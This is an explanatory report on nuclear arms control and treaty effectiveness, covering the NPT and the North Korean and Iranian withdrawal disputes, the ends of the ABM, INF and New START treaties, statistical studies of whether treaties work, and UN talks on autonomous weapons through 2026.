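The NPT's first 25 years ended in 1995, and on 11 May its parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. To win over reluctant governments, the conference also set goals for disarmament and adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The extension made the treaty more secure, but non-nuclear states gave up the chance to demand progress on Article VI at periodic renewals.

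### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, so in February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. On 11 June, a day before the notice would have taken effect, it "suspended" the withdrawal after talks with the United States.

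Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained in the notice period for its 1993 withdrawal.

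This argument was weak, because Article X does not provide for pausing a notice. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice before it takes effect. If the 1993 suspension was a revocation, North Korea had to give a new three-month notice and could not leave before 10 April 2003. Lawyers also dispute whether it properly notified every other party, and whether American hostility and the IAEA's demands were "extraordinary events". The last objection is hard to press, because Article X leaves that judgement to the withdrawing state.

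The other NPT states never ruled on whether North Korea was still a party. At later NPT meetings, the chairs kept its nameplate themselves so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. The usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, the day before the latest date on which the withdrawal could have taken effect, and took no action. It responded firmly only after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, when Resolution 1718 imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. This wording left open whether the withdrawal was valid, because a state can retract an announcement whether or not it had legal effect. The resolution also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, so North Korea has a binding duty under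 the UN Charter to disarm even if it lawfully left the NPT.

The three months' notice gave the Council time to act in 2003, but its permanent members disagreed on what to do. In 2009 the Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT. The Council tightened the sanctions on North Korea several times up to 2017. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions.

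### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for about eighteen years. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, adopted a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

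In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

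The JCPOA was a political commitment and not a treaty, so President Obama did not need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which he would not have obtained. For the same reason, President Trump could abandon the deal in May 2018 without giving notice. The IAEA had repeatedly reported until then that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching to 60 per cent. A treaty with a normal withdrawal clause would have made the American exit slower and more awkward, but it would probably not have prevented it.

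The Security Council had endorsed the JCPOA in Resolution 2231, which had an unusual enforcement clause. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A veto would therefore bring the sanctions back, whereas Baruch had wanted to stop vetoes from blocking penalties. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned that September.

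Russia and China dispute this. Iran argues that Resolution 2231 and every measure under it expired on 18 October 2025. It repeated this position in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in the Tehran Times article *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). Its argument holds only if the three European governments had no right to restore the sanctions before that date in October 2025.

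### The strikes on Iran and the lost uranium

The IAEA had also been asking Iran since 2019 to explain uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Iran never gave what the agency called "technically credible answers", according to WTOP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States soon joined in.

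Both governments said they were acting in self-defence, while the Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal. The NPT does not specifically forbid attacks on safeguarded sites, so their legality falls under the UN Charter. A finding of non-compliance does not authorise anyone to use force, and neither government had the Security Council's permission.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, starting a wider war. Since June 2025, inspectors have visited unaffected sites such as the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, but none of the bombed ones. They also cannot check an additional enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran disclosed just before the first strikes. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Los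 Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The most urgent uncertainty concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors should normally check every month. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Enriching it to the 90 per cent typical of weapons would take little extra work. Only seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 988 of the 1,000 atoms to reach 60 per cent, and then only about four more to reach 90 per cent.

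In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This finding does not mean that Iran is building a bomb. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in late October that since June 2025 inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. But satellite images cannot show whether someone moved the uranium.

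Iran links the return of inspectors to an end to the war and to American threats. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA probably wanted access to judge how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Two weeks later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said in JNS's *Iran* that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks. These demands serve Iran's interests, but the fear behind them is reasonable. Coe and Vaynman argued that states resist inspections that could help an enemy attack them, and Iran's enemy has already attacked it twice.

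Iran's position is harder to justify legally. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". That may excuse a delay in admitting inspectors to damaged sites under threat of attack, but it doesn't explain why Iran has not sent updated written reports on its nuclear material. Iran also cannot easily call its refusal a countermeasure against the United States. A countermeasure may suspend only duties owed to the state that broke the law, and Iran owes its safeguards obligations to the IAEA and the other NPT parties as well. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Council access was "Iran's legal obligation".

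The IAEA board has taken a harder line on Iran in 2026. In June it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full information on Iran's uranium stocks (Cakirtekin, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against both resolutions. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia and China can also veto any action by the Council.

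### Iran's standing in the NPT

Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026. Members of parliament had introduced a withdrawal bill in March, and on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the government to study leaving. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026), this request carries more weight than another demand from hardline members of parliament. On 23 November the foreign ministry said it had received no decision to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that a senior lawmaker said the same day that parliament would act quickly if the state's leaders decided to withdraw.

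If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, it would have a stronger claim to "extraordinary events" than North Korea had, because two nuclear-armed states had bombed its safeguarded plants. Its NPT safeguards would lapse after three months, though it would remain responsible for earlier violations. By staying in the treaty while keeping out inspectors, who have legal rights they cannot use, Iran retains the protection of membership and can still threaten to leave.

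### The ends of the ABM and INF treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, under its withdrawal clause. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from building defences it needed against missiles from terrorists or hostile states such as North Korea, and he did not accuse Russia of cheating.

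President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia gave up on START II, a 1993 agreement that would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads but never took effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences. Russia may have wanted some of them anyway, but the ABM Treaty's negotiators had expected defences to encourage new weapons in this way.

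The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, ended after an alleged breach. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia had first tested it to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships. Russia had then, it said, tested the missile to less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of prohibited range. Russia said the missile could not reach 500 km and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

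The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the dispute. Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers in January 2019, but the empty canister gave little indication of the missile's range. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and withdrew six months later. NATO governments supported its accusation against Russia. The United States had another reason to leave, since China was not a party and had built hundreds of missiles of a kind that the treaty barred the United States from having. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but it dropped this promise in August 2025.

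### New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty also capped the total of deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers at 800, to limit how quickly either side could expand. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

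START I had assigned every missile of a type the same number of warheads. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors checked a sample, but each bomber counted as one warhead. The two sides exchanged data every six months and notified each other when they moved missiles or bombers. They had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic stopped them.

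Inspections under New START never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Western sanctions kept its own teams from travelling. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would keep to its numerical limits. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, so Russia cited American breaches and changed circumstances, including American military aid to Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Aid to Ukraine did not breach any limit in New START, and it did not change Russia's duties under the treaty radically enough to meet the test in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

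In response, the United States stopped sending Russia most of the data it owed and called this a countermeasure. The move did not persuade Russia to return, and both sides lost information. In early 2025 the State Department reported that it could not tell whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number. Both sides could still use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not warheads.

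New START expired on 5 February 2026. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for not extending it. But the treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin had instead offered to keep the limits voluntarily for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it.

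### Three governments with different conditions

Six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. A source told the paper that the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. Russia also wants any wider agreement to take account of British and French weapons. Britain and France refuse, because their arsenals are much smaller.

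China gives the same reason. Kommersant's *Три в уме* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of about 4,400 usable warheads in Russia, 3,700 in the United States and 620 in China. Chinese officials say the two largest powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to reduce their forces first. China has instead proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

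China's argument is reasonable as a comparison of arsenals, but it gives the United States little reassurance while the Chinese arsenal is growing. Equal limits at the New START level would let China more than double its force, while limits at present levels would make its inferiority permanent. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. This would barely constrain China, which is unlikely to reach that number, but the agreement could be unstable without verification.

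Negotiations on a new treaty had not begun when the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Reuters noted that their declaration did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. The United States and Russia still carry out some older agreements on preventing accidents, including one that requires notice of missile launches.

### Three review conferences without a final document

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote, but they have always sought consensus on a final document, so one government can block agreement. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the last three conferences failed to reach consensus. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected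 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May. The last draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected any such reference and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus. He said other sections had also caused difficulties.

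Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might produce more final documents, but Arab governments would find this difficult to accept because they had agreed to the indefinite extension in 1995 partly in return for the resolution on the Middle East. A document that ignored the bombing of safeguarded plants would also have left out the year's most serious dispute about the treaty.

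Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but earlier conferences failed too, and only four of the eleven have agreed on a substantive final document. Such a document can record new political promises and show how the parties jointly interpret the treaty, so the NPT is harder to adapt without one. But the parties' duties come from the treaty, which has had no expiry date since 1995. Each party remains bound until it withdraws, and one party's breach does not end the treaty for the others.

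### What is in force in December 2026

| Agreement | Status |
|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | In force |
| NPT (1968) | In force indefinitely; North Korea's membership disputed |
| Treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia | In force |
| US–Russian agreement on notifying missile launches (1988) | In force |
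| Additional Protocols to IAEA safeguards agreements (from 1997) | In force for more than 140 states, but not Iran |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | In force for its parties, none of them nuclear-armed |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Not in force |
| ABM Treaty, START I, INF Treaty and New START | Ended in 2002, 2009, 2019 and 2026 respectively |

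## What statistical studies say about treaty effects

Some of these treaties have been in force for more than fifty years, but their parties might have behaved the same way without them. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much the NPT reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and to find out whether treaties in other fields achieve what their drafters intended.

### Nine nuclear states and 12,187 warheads

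At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). He expected 15 or 20 by 1975, according to a summary by Realtime1960s. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

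Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the NPT's effect. He was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one. In 1970 there were only six nuclear states, including Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. That was four fewer than he had forecast, but the NPT entered into force only that March, so it can hardly account for the difference.

The record since then looks better for the treaty. Six states built nuclear weapons in the 23 years before the NPT opened for signature, and only four have done so in the 58 years since, although many more countries now have the necessary industry. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea may be an exception, because American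 intelligence suspected in the 1990s that it already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, regularly updated) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Armed forces hold about 9,745 of the remaining warheads for possible use, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own about 86 per cent of the total.

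Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of this decline happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements for it. The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to about 11,000 in 1994, before START I entered into force. Neither START I nor the INF Treaty required anyone to dismantle a warhead. In late 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced, without a treaty, that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. The treaties probably made these cuts easier by letting each side see what the other still had, but the end of the rivalry explains more of the decline.

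The total number of nuclear warheads may soon rise again. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and no treaty has limited its size.

### Why members can look compliant

Comparing NPT members with non-members does not by itself show the treaty's effect, because states choose whether to join. If only states that do not want a bomb join, the members will look compliant even if the treaty does nothing. This is called the selection problem.

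Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons, and that ten of the other 20 would build a bomb without a treaty. In one scenario, only the 80 uninterested states join the treaty, and it has no effect. In another, diplomatic pressure also brings in ten of the interested states, including five that would have built a bomb, and the treaty stops all five.

| | Treaty has no effect | Treaty prevents five nuclear states |
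|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 90 |
| Members that build a bomb | 0 | 0 |
| Non-members | 20 | 10 |
| Non-members that build a bomb | 10 | 5 |
| Share of non-members that build a bomb | 50% | 50% |

In both versions, no member builds a bomb and half of the non-members do. A researcher who assumed that members would otherwise have built bombs at the same rate as non-members would conclude that the treaty prevented 40 new nuclear states in the first version and 45 in the second. The true numbers are zero and five. To find them, the researcher would have to know which members had wanted a bomb, and governments that want one usually hide it.

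Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If diplomats concentrate on getting the governments they suspect most to join, the members will include many states that are likely to cheat. A government may also inherit a treaty it would not have signed, and be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing its plans.

### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their method and results. For each country-year (one country in one year), they used several of the country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT. They then matched country-years that were similar in these respects but differed in whether the country was in the treaty. Because the matched countries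 appeared about equally likely to join, comparing their behaviour gives better evidence of the treaty's effect than simply comparing members with non-members.

In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members of the NPT and 1.14 per cent for members. Membership was associated with a reduction of about five-sixths. Members were also less likely to acquire a bomb.

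Matching works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both joining the treaty and wanting a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that they could not measure all of it. They calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse their finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong. That makes it harder to attribute the result to selection alone, but a weaker unmeasured influence could still have inflated the estimate.

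One such influence may come from how they measured governments' preferences, which they inferred partly from the other treaties each state had joined. In a separate article, *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, Lupu (2016) found that economics, and trade in particular, best predicts which treaties states favour. A state's treaty record may therefore reveal more about its commercial interests than about its military plans. In the early 1970s, for example, South Korea had an export-based economy and a secret nuclear weapons project.

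The data are also limited. Few states have pursued nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. Almost every state has now joined the NPT, which leaves few non-members for comparison. Any estimate therefore depends heavily on the 1970s and 1980s, when countries such as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had not yet joined.

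Other studies have found less favourable results. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies of the NPT and proliferation. Six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A study with so few cases can easily miss a real effect, so those seven do not show that the treaty is ineffective. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's own statistical estimate the most credible so far, but warns that the NPT's true effect may be impossible to identify from the historical data.

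### Alliances, pressure and cost

Security guarantees are one alternative explanation for the small number of nuclear states. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, but both relied on American protection. But a guarantee was not always enough, since Britain and France built their own weapons while they were members of NATO.

American pressure also mattered. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan joined the treaty in 1970 but continued suspicious nuclear work, which the United States forced it to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988.

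The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when US law made the threat credible. States that depended heavily on the United States did not start programmes. The states that did had little to lose from sanctions, so the sanctions imposed on them usually failed. Sanctions, like the NPT, are hard to evaluate because there is little evidence of the programmes they prevented.

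Cost and technical difficulty stopped other countries. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s, partly because the money would have come out of its conventional forces, and it had little left to renounce when it joined the NPT. Libya secretly bought nuclear equipment for years while it was a member of the NPT, but it was still far from a weapon when it gave up in 2003.

These explanations are only partly alternatives to the treaty. If American pressure made a country both join the NPT and abandon its weapons programme, a statistical study may attribute the effect of that pressure to the treaty. But pressure is easier to apply when inspectors can detect a programme early and the government has promised not to have one. In Taiwan, international inspections raised suspicions that the United States then acted on. The NPT probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than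 the gap between members and non-members suggests. The statistics cannot show how much it would have achieved without American power behind it.

### A review of 224 studies

The largest study of treaties across different fields is much more pessimistic. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. The treaties covered trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security.

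Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, the combined results showed no measurable benefit. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

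The review also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to be more effective, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from signature than from ratification or entry into force, which suggests that the negotiations themselves influence governments.

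The title is stronger than the data support. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or lack rigorous studies that could show a benefit. These are very different conclusions, and the method makes them hard to separate. To combine studies with different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a Z above about 2 is statistically significant.

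Suppose a trade treaty and a security treaty each improve their outcomes by 2 units. Trade researchers have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, so their standard error might be 0.5, which gives a Z of 4. Security researchers have only a few wars or weapons programmes to study. If their standard error is 2, their Z is only 1. Only the trade treaty would appear to work, although both effects are the same size. Differences in data could therefore explain part of the gap between the fields.

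Combining studies doesn't remove the selection problem either. States may accept sanctions only in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Results can also change with the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2019) notes that an earlier analysis by Simmons linked ratification of that convention to slightly higher measles vaccination. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members.

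The review's finding on transparency applies poorly to arms control. In human rights treaties, transparency usually means that governments report on themselves, whereas INF inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory. The review also excluded agreements between two countries, such as SALT, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. The NPT has no automatic penalties, though outside pressure may have partly made up for this.

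The review's conclusion has since been used in debates about new treaties. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* (2024), for example, cites it to question whether a vaccine-sharing treaty would work without enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman go further, arguing that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. Their claim is too strong, because the evidence cannot reliably show whether a treaty had little effect or was poorly studied.

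### A treaty among a few leading states

All these studies estimate average effects across many countries. But a treaty on a technology that only a few states can develop, such as the most advanced AI, would depend on those states. If 190 countries joined and complied but the two leaders stayed out, members' average compliance would be high, but the treaty would do almost nothing about the danger. The NPT studies mainly concern states that had no bomb and might have wanted one, so they offer little evidence about whether a state that is already ahead would agree to stop.

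More data from such a treaty would not help much, because there would be so few cases. Suppose that four states lead in a technology, two of them join a ban and comply, and the other two build the forbidden system. This is the clearest result the treaty's supporters could hope for. But if two of the four were always going to build the system, and joining had nothing to do with their plans, the builders would be equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs of states. Only one of those pairs is the two non-members, so this result would occur by chance about 17 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent.

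The finding about small forums gives some support to a treaty among a few states, though Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern only "suggestive". The forums whose treaties had measurable effects were economic bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the World Trade Organization, and reciprocity restrains trading partners better than military rivals. The closest precedents for a treaty between such rivals are the US–Soviet agreements that the review left out.

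## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, 2013 to 2026

The longest-running attempt at a treaty on a military use of AI began in 2013, when the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention. A treaty without them would not cover many of the most advanced weapons, but under the CCW's rules any one of them can block a treaty.

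### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone activates it, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Anews explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is autonomous, even if it follows simple fixed rules and uses no AI, but a drone whose pilot chooses every target over a video link is not.

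Governments argued for years about how to define an autonomous weapon, partly because a broad definition would cover defences that many navies already use. The draft definition in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) covered a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if the operator had set the description of the target in advance.

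The definition that governments accepted in September 2026 also depends on what a weapon can do. The chair of the talks explained in a United Nations transcript that the weapon's intended purpose makes no difference. A missile that can only pursue a column of tanks chosen by its crew would apparently fall outside the definition. A drone that can search a valley and attack any tank it finds would fall within it, because the drone selects which tanks to attack.

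### The CCW and the ban on blinding lasers

The CCW is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detailed rules to protocols. Its protocols cover several types of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, and a new protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, and it has no inspectors to check that they comply.

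The parties decide by consensus. A government that wants a weapon has a reason to block a protocol against it rather than let the others adopt it and stay out. A protocol can make the weapon a political liability even for states that do not join, and it may eventually help a customary rule to form.

In October 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon, and the United States had been developing others. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its position that year.

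The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons required armies to give up little. They kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, because the protocol does not cover lasers that blind someone incidentally. Autonomy would be much harder to give up, because a drone that finds its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can send out many of them. The protocol therefore shows that the CCW can act early, but only in a case where the main military powers had little to lose.

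### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, fully applies to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are soft law and do not prohibit any weapon.

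Many governments wanted a two-tier treaty. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. At the review conference of December 2021, most parties wanted to start negotiating. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. The conference settled on ten more days of talks.

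In 2023 the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let governments draft rules without first agreeing whether the result would be a treaty. The experts met for 30 days over three years and finished on 5 September 2026.

The agreed elements define autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance. They also cover ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

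States weakened the text to reach consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes. The final version dropped ethical considerations and references to the design and development of weapons. It also no longer mentioned whether a weapon is predictable and reliable, or whether people can explain and trace what it did. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute.

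The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Brazil also regretted that the text no longer clearly recognised the existing ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited. A few weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, had argued that the paragraph on this ban, together with the requirement of predictability, put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC, 2026).

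France and Spain said the text still had two tiers, while Cuba said it had lost them. The two tiers seem to have survived, but Türkiye accepted even the paragraphs containing the word "must" only as restatements of duties each state already has. It also stated for the record that by agreeing it was not acknowledging these paragraphs as settled customary law. Without that statement, other governments might later have cited Türkiye's agreement as evidence of *opinio juris*.

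### Is existing law enough?

Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how humans control them. India warned against stigmatising new technology. The case against further restrictions has some merit, since frightened or tired soldiers also misidentify targets, and general rules can cover weapons nobody has invented yet.

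General rules leave commanders with a practical problem, however, because the same software can endanger civilians more in one place than in another. Suppose that a drone's software recognises 95 per cent of tanks but also mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a valley with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, the drone would attack an average of 9.5 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles. In a town with ten tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would attack an average of 9.5 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets would be civilian.

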